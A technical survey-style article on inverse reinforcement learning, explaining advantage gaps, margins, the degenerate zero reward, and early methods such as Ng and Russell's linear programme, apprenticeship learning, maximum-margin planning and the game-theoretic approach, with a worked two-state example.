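# Learning reward functions from expert actions with policy-matching and advantage-based losses

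## Rewards, values and the gap between chosen and best actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and IRL assumes that the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a known reward and searches for good behaviour. The reward is easy to specify for chess, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but harder for driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list what a driver trades off (following distance, speed, pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane) and say that they could not confidently write down the weights, even though both can drive.

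Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the first algorithms for the problem. They intended the algorithms for learning a skill from an expert and for finding out what reward a natural system optimises. Economists had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the two fields have converged on much the same mathematics.

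One family of methods scores a candidate reward against the expert's individual choices. Some measure how far the chosen action falls short of the best action available under that reward. Others compare the policy that the reward implies with the expert's policy in each state. In this literature, "expert" means the agent whose actions are recorded, who may choose badly.

### States, policies and values

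The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

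The return is the discounted sum of rewards along a run:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, a reward one step away counts for half as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away for a quarter. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy, $V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G\mid s_0=s]$. The action value is the expected return from taking one particular action first and following the policy afterwards:

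$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

The difference between the two is the advantage, $\mathrm{Adv}^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$. As Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes, advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices, so under an arbitrary policy some actions can have positive advantages. A positive advantage marks an action that would improve on the policy. An optimal policy leaves no such room: the best action in each state has advantage zero and every worse action has a negative one. The optimal values, written with a star, satisfy Bellman's equations:

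$$V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a),\qquad Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s').$$

### A two-state example

An example environment has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". "Stay" always leaves the agent where it is, and "move" always takes it to the other state. The agent gets a reward of 1 for staying in B and 0 for anything else. The discount factor is 0.5.

In B, the best plan is to stay forever, which gives a total discounted reward of $1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$, so $V^*(B)=2$. From A, the best plan is to move to B, which gives no immediate reward but reaches a state of value 2 one step later, so $V^*(A)=0.5\times 2=1$. The four action values follow.

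| State | Action | Reward now | Next state | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | move | 0 | B | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0 |
| A | stay | 0 | A | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | stay | 1 | B | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0 |
| B | move | 0 | A | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | −1.5 |

In larger problems we can't read the values off like this, so value iteration computes them by starting from a guess and applying Bellman's equation repeatedly. Here, from a guess of zero everywhere, the value of B goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 towards 2, while the value of A goes 0, 0.5, 0.75 towards 1. Each application, or sweep, shrinks the error by the factor $\gamma$. An inverse method that tries many candidate rewards may have to solve for the values again each time, and Rawat and Rust estimate that one sweep takes on the order of the number of actions times the square of the number of states in operations.

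### The advantage gap and the margin

Suppose the expert took action $a_E$ in state $s$, and let $r$ now be a candidate reward, a guess that may have nothing to do with what the expert wants. The advantage gap is the best action value in that state minus the value of the expert's action, both under the candidate:

$$g_r(s,a_E)=\max_a Q^*_r(s,a)-Q^*_r(s,a_E).$$

The gap between the values of the best action and the chosen one is the negative of the advantage under the optimal policy. It is never negative and is zero exactly when the expert's action is among the best. The action values assume optimal behaviour from the next step on, even if the expert will make another mistake, so the gap measures only the value lost by this one choice.

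The margin compares the expert's action with its closest rival instead:

$$m_r(s,a_E)=Q^*_r(s,a_E)-\max_{a\neq a_E}Q^*_r(s,a).$$

Each gap can be computed from the corresponding margin, since $g_r=\max(0,-m_r)$, but the margin can't always be recovered from the gap. The gap is zero whenever the expert's action is at least tied for best, whereas the margin differs between a tie, a narrow lead and a large lead.

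In the two-state example, an expert who moves in A and stays in B has a gap of zero in both states. The wrong actions, staying in A and leaving B, have gaps of 0.5 and 1.5, which are also the expert's margins in those states. The gap for leaving B is three times as large because leaving gives up an immediate reward and also delays the later ones.

### The inverse problem and behavioural cloning

The inverse problem is to find a reward $r$ that explains an expert's choices. In the simplest version, the expert's policy must be optimal under $r$. The inputs are the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and a list of pairs $(s_i,a_i)$, where $a_i$ is the action the expert took in state $s_i$.

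Behavioural cloning uses the same list of pairs and skips the reward altogether. It treats the state as an input and the expert's action as a label, and trains a classifier. Murphy writes the objective as

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{expert}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the learned probabilities predict the expert's. Cloning needs no transition probabilities and no planning, which makes it cheap and a serious competitor. Its known weakness is in the subscript. The average runs over states that the expert visits, while the learner, once it acts for itself, visits states that depend on its own earlier mistakes. A small error on the expert's states can become a large one on the learner's.

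In the two-state example, for instance, an expert who starts in B never leaves, so the record contains only B. A policy cloned from that record has no basis for choosing an action in A. But a planner that knows the dynamics and happens to guess correctly that staying in B is rewarded will choose the right action in A, even without data from A.

### What a reward is good for

The first use of a reward is planning in situations where the expert was never observed. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a driver who turns right at a particular intersection. Cloning learns to turn right there, while IRL looks for the features of the route that made the turn worth taking.

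Abbeel and Ng measured how much data this can save. They used grids of 128 by 128 cells, each divided into 64 blocks, only a few of which had rewards. Each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. Their reward learner came close to the expert's performance with only a handful of expert trajectories. A direct mimic, which copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen one and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more. The comparison somewhat favored the reward learner, which had an exact planner, knew the dynamics, and knew that reward was constant within each block. It therefore had to find only 64 numbers, while the mimic had to learn actions for thousands of cells. The result supports reward learning when the reward is simpler than the policy and the features needed to express the reward are available.

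Transfer is a more demanding use because the environment changes. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of drivers recorded on a closed test track whose successors must drive on city streets. Imitation may be enough on the track, but the streets have different dynamics and perhaps a different discount factor.

Suppose someone rewires the controls in state A of the two-state example, so that "move" leaves the agent in A and "stay" takes it to B. A clone of the original expert, placed in A, presses "move" forever and earns nothing, while a planner with the true reward presses "stay", reaches B and earns a return of 1. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) reports a similar failure on its own test problem, where a cloned policy used in a new environment could produce "quite meaningless behaviors".

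This has gone furthest in practice in route choice. A traveller's preference for safe roads can be used to plan a trip to a new destination, and Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, whose recommendations improved global route quality by 16–24%. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) cautions that a reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference, a condition that applies well beyond roads. For example, if travellers in one city avoid a type of road because it is always jammed, a reward that records a dislike of that type of road will mislead in a city where traffic flows freely.

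Economists sometimes need the reward function itself, because they want to know whether a policy change would leave people better off, and a model that only predicts actions doesn't measure welfare. Rawat and Rust cite Denmark, which had long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past behaviour gave almost no evidence of how people would respond to other tax rates. A model that only imitated car buyers under that tax could not have forecast the effects of changing it. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other rates. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol raised most citizens' welfare and total revenue from cars while cutting emissions.

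### The all-zero reward

All of these uses need the right reward, or something close to it, and a small advantage gap is no evidence of having found one. Set every reward in the two-state example to zero. Every state value is then zero, every action value is zero, and the gap is

$$g_0(s,a)=0-0=0$$

for both actions in both states. The expert who moves in A and stays in B fits perfectly. So does an expert who does the reverse, and so does one who tosses a coin. Paying the same amount $c$ for everything works just as well, since every action value becomes $2c$.

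Ng and Russell identified this degeneracy as a key issue from the start. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still lists the zero reward among the many that explain the same behaviour. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) notes that such degenerate rewards are feasible but do not distinguish the expert's policy from any other.

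The problem gets worse when the expert makes mistakes. Suppose the expert stays in A, which leaves a gap of 0.5 under the true reward. Dividing the reward by 100 cuts the gap to 0.005 but doesn't explain the expert's behaviour any better. A method that only minimises the gap can always improve its score by shrinking the reward, until the reward is zero.

Minimizing the gap alone is not enough, because a reward of zero everywhere makes the gap zero for any expert. Requiring the expert's action to have a higher value than every other action by a positive margin excludes the zero reward, but the reward's scale must then be fixed too, because multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its margins by ten. Another solution is to model the expert's choices as noisy, using smoothed maxima called soft values. Under this model, the zero reward predicts that the expert chooses uniformly at random in every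 state, so it fits a consistent expert badly.

### Three goals

A learner can try to reproduce the expert's actions, perform as well as the expert, or recover the expert's reward. Papers often shift between these goals, even though achieving one does not guarantee achieving the next.

Two clones can score equally well at reproducing the expert's actions but earn different returns. In the two-state example, with A as the starting state, the first clone picks the wrong action 10% of the time in A and is perfect in B, while the second is perfect in A and errs 10% of the time in B. The expert's discounted visits to A and to B carry equal total weight (1 for A at the start, and $0.5+0.25+\dots=1$ for B), so the cloning objective gives both clones the same score. The expert earns a return of 1, the first clone about 0.95 and the second about 0.86. The second clone loses nearly three times as much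 as the first because it errs in B, where the advantage gap is large.

A learner can also perform as well as the expert without acting like the expert. Abbeel and Ng prove a guarantee only about the expected return, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their learner may choose one of several policies at the start of a run, with fixed probabilities, and follow it to the end. It then matches the expert only on average over those policies, none of which needs to act like the expert. Abbeel and Ng also say that the method "may never recover the expert's reward function". They tried it on five styles of simulated driving, each from two minutes of demonstration, and the learned policies resembled the demonstrated styles. As is usual with human experts, there was no true reward to check against, so they could report neither the return under it nor the accuracy of the weights,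 only that the weights mostly made intuitive sense.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) explicitly distinguished the last two goals. They treated learning the reward as an end in itself in some settings, such as eliciting preferences, and as a means to a policy in others.

Recovering the reward is the hardest of the three because a false reward can also make the expert's actions best, as the two-state example shows. If staying in B still gives a reward of 1, but moving out of A now gives 1 as well, both states have a value of 2 and the wrong action in each has a value of 1. The expert's actions are still best, with a margin of 1 in each state. The smallest margin is therefore larger than under the true reward, where the margin in A is only 0.5. Planning with the false reward in the original environment reproduces all the expert's actions and gives exactly the expert's return.

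If the controls in A are rewired again so that "move" keeps the agent in A and "stay" takes it to B, the false reward gives 1 for each press of "move", for a return of 2, while pressing "stay" yields only 1. The planner therefore presses "move" forever and gets no true reward, so it does no better than the clone. This error differs from potential shaping, which changes the reward without changing optimal behaviour.

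More data from the original environment cannot rule out the false reward, since it already fully explains the expert's behaviour there. Observing the expert with the rewired controls would rule it out, because the expert presses "stay" in A, and that choice has a gap of 1 under the false reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on this principle, using demonstrations from sufficiently different dynamics to make transfer possible. Because demonstrations take effort to collect, the method first cycles through the available environments and then picks the ones that most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward.

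## The first objectives compare the expert with the alternatives (2000 to 2008)

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem for control engineers, which is to find every performance index that a given control law optimises. Kalman solved it for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic losses. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow IRL to start from either the agent's policy or its observed behaviour. These two inputs lead to different algorithms. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presents three, two that start from the expert's complete policy and one that starts from a finite set of recorded runs.

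### When a reward makes a policy optimal

Ng and Russell put rewards on states, so that a candidate reward is a vector $R$ with one entry per state. Renumber the actions so that the expert's action in every state is $a_1$, and let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent always takes action $a$. The values of the expert's policy then satisfy $V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V$, which gives

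$$V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R.$$

The reward for being in a state is the same whatever the agent does there, so it drops out of any comparison between actions. Only the value of the next state matters. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition from Bellman's equations in this way: the expert's policy is optimal exactly when $P_{a_1}V\ge P_aV$ for every other action $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives the matrix condition

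$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every } a\neq a_1,$$

with one inequality for each state and each rival action. The condition is linear in $R$, although optimal behaviour is not a linear function of the reward. That is because the expert's policy is already known, so nobody has to search for the best one. The main expense is the linear system, which Rawat and Rust put at the order of the cube of the number of states.

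To apply this to the two-state example, give a reward $R_A$ for each step that starts in A and $R_B$ for each step that starts in B, whatever the action. The expert moves in A and stays in B, so $V(B)=2R_B$ and $V(A)=R_A+0.5\times 2R_B=R_A+R_B$. In both states the expert's action leads to B and the other one leads to A. Both inequalities therefore come out the same:

$$V(B)-V(A)=R_B-R_A\ \ge\ 0.$$

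Complete knowledge of the expert's policy has produced a single fact, that B pays at least as much as A.

### The linear programme

The all-zero reward satisfies these inequalities too, so Ng and Russell added an objective made of two heuristics. A good reward should separate the expert's action clearly from the next best one, and it should be small and simple. In terms of the margin $m_R$, the programme is

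$$\max_R\ \sum_s m_R(s,a_1)\;-\;\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|\qquad\text{subject to the matrix condition and } |R(s)|\le R_{\max}.$$

The bound $R_{\max}$ stops the margins from growing without limit. The second term is an L1 penalty, which tends to push entries of $R$ to exactly zero. Each margin contains a minimum over rival actions, which a linear programme can express by adding one variable per state and constraining it not to exceed any of the differences.

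In the two-state example each margin is $\gamma\,(V(B)-V(A))=0.5(R_B-R_A)$, and with rewards bounded by 1 the programme reduces to

$$\max\ (R_B-R_A)-\lambda\,(|R_A|+|R_B|).$$

Raising $R_B$ above zero by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the objective and subtracts a penalty of $\lambda\delta$. Lowering $R_A$ below zero by $\delta$ has the same effect. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the optimum puts both rewards at their bounds, $(R_A,R_B)=(-1,+1)$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the penalty exceeds the gain and the optimum is $(0,0)$. If $\lambda$ equals 1, every reward within the bounds that satisfies $R_A\le 0\le R_B$ is optimal.

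The penalty therefore determines the answer, because the expert's behaviour is identical in all three cases and contributes only the constraint $R_B\ge R_A$. The threshold also depends on convention. If we instead maximise the left side of the matrix condition, which lacks the factor $\gamma$, both differences double and the threshold moves from 1 to 2.

The choice of $(-1,+1)$ happens to do no harm here because it equals twice the reward $(0,1)$ minus a constant, and neither doubling a reward nor subtracting the same amount at every step of an endless run changes which policy is best. The penalty can do harm if there is a third state C that cannot be reached from A or B and whose only action leads to B. $R_C$ appears in no margin, so any positive $\lambda$ sets it to zero, even if the expert has a strong preference for reaching or avoiding C. A planner that uses this reward in a world where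 C is reachable will rank C above A and below B only because of the penalty.

Ng and Russell demonstrated their algorithms on simple problems with finite or continuous state spaces. In one problem, the true reward was non-zero in a single state, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces their finding that the estimated reward became simpler as $\lambda$ rose. This result is encouraging, but an L1 penalty suits this kind of problem best. When the true reward is spread over many states, the penalty pulls the estimate away from it.

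Continuous problems have infinitely many states and so infinitely many inequalities. Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s)=\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i(s)$, and looked for the weights. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the programme then checks the inequalities only at a sample of states and penalises violations. It allows violations because a limited set of features may be unable to express any nonzero reward that makes the expert optimal everywhere.

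### From actions to whole policies

Usually nobody has the expert's complete policy, only some recorded runs. Ng and Russell's third algorithm starts with random weights and one random policy, and The Gradient sets out the loop that follows:

1. Estimate the expert's return from the start state, and the return of every policy generated so far, by averaging over many runs.
2. Solve a linear programme for the weights $\alpha$ that maximise the differences between the expert's return and the returns of the generated policies.
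3. Find the optimal policy for the resulting reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning method, add it to the list and go back to step 1.

Step 2 is still a linear programme because the return is linear in the weights. The earlier programme compared the expert's action with the alternatives in each state, whereas this one compares complete policies from a given start. It therefore no longer requires the expert's actions in states that the recordings never reach. The loop ends after a large number of iterations and has no stopping rule with a guarantee.

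Abbeel and Ng supplied the rule. They assume a reward $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$ whose $k$ features lie between 0 and 1, with the absolute values of the weights summing to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy are its expected discounted feature totals,

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big],$$

and the expected return is then just $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If the learner's feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's $\mu_E$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

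$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\ \le\ \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\ \le\ \epsilon .$$

This holds for every allowed $w$, including the true one, so the learner doesn't need to know which one that is.

Given the policies found so far, each round looks for the weights under which the expert beats all of them by the widest amount:

$$t=\max_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\ \min_j\ w\cdot\big(\mu_E-\mu(\pi_j)\big).$$

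If $t\le\epsilon$, the search stops. Otherwise a planner computes the optimal policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi$, adds it to the list, and the search repeats. The bound on the length of $w$ turns the linear programme into a quadratic one, the same problem a support vector machine solves when it separates one labelled point, here the expert, from a set of others. The answer depends on the units of the features, since rescaling a feature changes which weight vectors have length 1. Abbeel and Ng also give a projection version that needs no quadratic solver during the search. It keeps a running point $\bar\mu$, moves it to the point closest to $\mu_E$ on the line from $\bar\mu$ towards the newest policy's feature expectations, and uses $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$ as the next reward weights.

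At the end, a person can inspect the policies and pick one, or a mixture of them can come within $\epsilon$ of $\mu_E$. Both versions stop after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. For a return within $\epsilon$ of the expert's with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to record $m\ge\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ expert trajectories. If no weighted sum of the features equals the true reward, the shortfall grows in proportion to the largest error in any state.

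The sample bound is very loose. For the 64-block grid used in the experiments, with $\gamma=0.99$, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, it requires about 100,000 trajectories, but a handful sufficed in practice. In the driving experiment, the careful driver spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and the learned policy 60.4%. The match was rougher for the driver who tried to hit other cars. That driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy 32%.

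In the two-state example, the features mark which state the agent is in, and the agent starts in A. The expert's feature expectations are $(1,1)$. If the first policy on the list stays in A forever, its feature expectations are $(2,0)$, and the separating direction is $(1,1)-(2,0)=(-1,1)$, or $(-0.71,0.71)$ at unit length. The optimal policy for that reward moves to B and stays there, which matches the expert exactly. In the next round $t=0$, because no weight vector separates this policy from the expert.

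The essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets Abbeel and Ng's reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's attempts so far. The learner then looks for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert's. Adversarial methods later built on the same alternation between fitting a classifier and updating the policy. This interpretation would explain why the weights carry no guarantee, since they reflect where the learner's last attempts differed from the expert. If the learner removed a difference early, it may have little effect on the final weights, even if the expert cares about it a lot.

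### Maximum-margin planning

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted to learn a single reward whose optimal policy behaves like the expert, even on maps the learner had never seen. They applied this to route planning for outdoor robots, where the planner needs a cost for every patch of ground and engineers were setting those costs by hand. To generalize to new maps, they learned one set of weights from many planning problems, each with its own map, start, goal and demonstrated path.

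The method also needs a loss $L_i(\pi)$ that adds up how badly policy $\pi$ departs from the demonstration on map $i$, for instance by charging 1 for each cell that the planner visits and the expert did not. The expert's path must then beat every alternative by a margin at least as large as the alternative's loss. A path that is nearly right may come close to the expert's, whereas a terrible path has to look much worse. Ratliff and colleagues start from a quadratic programme with slack variables, which let some constraints fail at a price. The slack is always exactly as large as the violation, so they can substitute it into the objective. In its simplest form the result is

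$$c(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\max_\pi\big[w\cdot\mu_i(\pi)+L_i(\pi)\big]-w\cdot\mu_i^E\Big)+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2 .$$

The maximum inside is an ordinary planning problem with an altered reward, in which the planner earns a bonus for every departure from the demonstration. Ratliff and colleagues call this the loss-augmented problem, and any fast planner can solve it, including the A* search that robots already use. If $\pi_i^*$ is the resulting plan on map $i$, the update is

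$$w\ \leftarrow\ w-\alpha\Big[\frac1n\sum_i\big(\mu_i(\pi_i^*)-\mu_i^E\big)+\lambda w\Big].$$

Each update increases the weights of features that the expert's path has more of than the plan, and decreases the weights of features that the plan has more of. The objective is convex but not differentiable everywhere, so the update is a subgradient step. The method can still converge even though individual updates can make the objective worse.

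A zero reward no longer fits for free. In the two-state example, charge a loss of 1 whenever the learner picks an action the expert wouldn't pick in that state. With $w=0$ the loss-augmented planner stays in A forever and collects $1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$, while the expert collects nothing, so the objective is 2. The update direction is $(2,0)-(1,1)=(1,-1)$, and a step of size $\alpha$ gives $w=(-\alpha,+\alpha)$. Along the line $w=(-a,a)$, for $a$ between 0 and 1, the objective works out as

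$$c=2(1-a)+\lambda a^2,$$

which is smallest at $a=1/\lambda$, or at $a=1$ when $\lambda$ is below 1. Increasing the penalty shrinks the reward smoothly and never quite removes it, whereas Ng and Russell's programme drops to zero at a threshold. The loss supplies the scale that the data lack. It is still an outside choice, however: doubling the loss and halving $\lambda$ doubles the learned reward without any change in the expert's behaviour.

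The guarantees concern optimisation and planning mistakes. With a constant step size of at most $1/\lambda$, the weights converge geometrically to within a fixed distance of the minimum. With steps that shrink like $1/t$, they converge to the minimum itself, but more slowly. In an online version, the learner plans on one map after another and sees the right path after each attempt. If some weight vector $w^*$ satisfies every margin, the total loss over $n$ maps is at most of order $\|w^*\|\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$, so the average loss per map goes to zero. These guarantees do not imply that $w$ is near the expert's reward. Ratliff and colleagues state that they aim to mimic behaviour and take no position on whether an underlying reward exists.

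In Ratliff and colleagues' experiments, learning costs for a planner produced better paths than predicting each step directly. Maximum-margin planning learned to follow roads in a different region after training on one demonstrated path on a satellite image. Training on another path taught it to hide among trees. On laser-scan data, they also trained a classifier to predict the next step. It was right 70–85% of the time but still produced poor paths, perhaps partly because they found it hard to design good features for it. A cost map learned from hand-labelled regions did better than the classifier but clearly worse than maximum-margin planning, even though the labeller had already seen the maps that maximum-margin planning produced.

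Ratliff and colleagues also object to feature matching itself. A learner that matches all the expert's feature expectations performs about as well as the expert under every possible weighting of the features. If there is one true weighting, the learner only needs to perform well under that one. Matching all the expectations may also be impossible on a new map.

### A game against the worst reward

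Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, noticed a different drawback. Abbeel and Ng's bound has two sides, so the learner's performance stays close to the expert's even when the expert is a poor driver.

Their remedy uses one more piece of knowledge, the sign of each feature. People often know that speed is good and collisions are bad without knowing the exchange rate between them. Write every feature so that more of it is better, and the true weights are non-negative. Scale them to sum to 1. The learner then picks a policy $\psi$, possibly a random mixture, while an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst relative to the expert:

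$$v^*=\max_\psi\ \min_w\ \big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

This is a zero-sum game, and von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the two operations to be swapped without changing the value. The learner then moves second and can choose the optimal policy for the given weights, which can't do worse than the expert. So $v^*$ is never negative.

The payoff table of this game has a column for every deterministic policy, too many to write down. Syed and Schapire therefore adapted a multiplicative-weights method by Freund and Schapire that doesn't need the whole table. All features start with equal weight. In each round, the learner plans for the current weights, compares the resulting policy with the expert on each feature, and multiplies each weight $W_i$ by $\beta^{G_i}$, where $\beta$ is slightly below 1 and $G_i$ is a rescaled measure of how far the policy exceeds the expert on feature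 $i$. Features on which the learner is ahead lose weight fastest, so the next plan concentrates on the others. After $T$ rounds, the learner picks one of the $T$ policies at random and follows it throughout.

With enough rounds and trajectories, the learner's return is, with high probability, at least the expert's plus $v^*-\epsilon$. This is only a lower bound, so the learner can do better than the expert. The number of rounds needed grows like $\ln k$ instead of $k\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of features. For 64 features, $\ln k$ is about 4 and $k\ln k$ is about 266.

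The two-state example shows where the improvement comes from when the expert is bad. Suppose the expert starts in A and stays, and the features are "in B", which is 1 in B and 0 in A, and "not in A", which is 0 in B and −1 in A. The expert's feature expectations are $(0,-2)$. Moving to B and staying there gives $(1,-1)$, which is better by 1 on both features and hence better by 1 under every allowed weighting. The value of the game is 1. A policy that matched the expert's feature expectations would have stayed in A.

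Syed and Schapire compared their method with the projection algorithm in a small driving simulator, where the features rewarded speed and penalised collisions and leaving the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method, from fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
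| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method, from bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the same, so the method drove no differently with a bad expert than with no demonstration, and the whole improvement came from the signs of the features. The fast expert did contribute, since the learner kept the speed and halved the collisions. When a feature's sign is unknown, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, and the method goes back to mimicking the expert.

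These algorithms have different origins but are closely related. In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Szepesvári (2008) wrote them in one notation to compare them on a language task, and showed that the projection algorithm is a special case of maximum-margin planning. They also derived a perceptron, a simple error-correcting rule, from maximum-margin planning. Syed and Schapire's method is the variant of that perceptron that updates the weights by multiplication instead of addition.

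### The return gap is a sum of advantage gaps

One quantity recurs in all three whole-policy methods. The return gap is the best achievable return under a candidate reward minus the expert's return under the same reward:

$$\Delta_w=\max_\pi w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E .$$

Without the loss term, maximum-margin planning minimises the average of $\Delta_w$ plus a penalty. Syed and Schapire's $v^*$, after the minimum and maximum are swapped, is the smallest $\Delta_w$ over the allowed rewards, so if it is positive, no allowed reward makes the expert optimal. Abbeel and Ng's $t$ is the same difference with its sign reversed and the maximum taken over the policies found so far.

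This looks like a different kind of measurement from the advantage gap, which concerns a single choice in a single state. In fact the return gap is a discounted sum of advantage gaps. Take any reward $r$ with optimal values $V^*$ and $Q^*$, and let the expert's path be $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$ The advantage gap at step $t$ is

$$g_r(s_t,a_t)=V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)=V^*(s_t)-r(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

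Multiply by $\gamma^t$, add over all steps and take the expectation over the expert's paths:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t g_r(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^\infty\big[\gamma^tV^*(s_t)-\gamma^{t+1}V^*(s_{t+1})\big]-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t).$$

In the first sum on the right each term cancels against part of the next, and only $V^*(s_0)$ survives, because $\gamma^tV^*(s_t)$ shrinks to zero. Hence

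$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t g_r(s_t,a_t)\;=\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_0)\big]-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t).$$

The right side is the return gap. The derivation holds even if the expert performs poorly or acts differently on different visits to the same state.

The two-state example with its original reward, which pays 1 for staying in B, provides a check. Suppose an expert starts in A, stays there once, then moves to B and stays. The first choice has a gap of 0.5 and all later choices have a gap of zero, so the sum is 0.5. The expert reaches B at step 2 and earns $0.25+0.125+\dots=0.5$, while the best policy earns 1, so the lost return is also 0.5. An expert who stays in A twice has discounted gaps of 0.5 and $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, which sum to 0.75. This expert earns 0.25, so the lost return is again equal to the sum.

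The identity also applies to the margin in maximum-margin planning. The expert's loss is zero, so on a single map the bracket in that objective is the expert's return gap under the loss-augmented reward, which is a sum of advantage gaps under the same reward. At $w=0$ in the two-state example, this reward is 1 for each departure from the expert's action, so both states have an optimal value of 2. Following the expert for one step and departing at every later step has a value of only 1. Each of the expert's choices therefore has an advantage gap of 1, and the discounted gaps sum to $1+0.5+0.25+\dots=2$, the figure found above.

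An inverse method can therefore estimate the return gap of any candidate reward from recorded state–action pairs, provided it can compute $Q^*$ for that reward. It discounts the gap of each recorded choice by its time step, adds up the discounted gaps in each run, and averages the totals over the runs. Averaging over the pairs without discounting gives a slightly different objective, in which a mistake at step 50 counts as much as one at step 0.

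The weights also depend on whose path the gaps are summed along. A clone's lost return is the sum of gaps along its own path, but the expert's recordings cover only the states that the expert visits. If an expert starts in B and never leaves, a reward that makes staying in B optimal has a return gap of zero from that start, regardless of which action it makes optimal in A. Ng and Russell's first programme does constrain the reward's implications for A, because it adds up margins over all states with equal weight, but it requires the expert's action in A as input.

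## Matching the expert's policy through a reward (2007 to 2009)

A learner that matches the expert's return may still act quite differently from the expert. Behavioural cloning targets the actions themselves but has nothing to go on in states that the expert avoids. Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, combined the two approaches. They kept a supervised loss on the policy, as in cloning, but let the policy vary only through a reward:

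$$\min_\theta\ J(\pi_\theta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \pi_\theta=\text{a near-optimal policy for } r_\theta .$$

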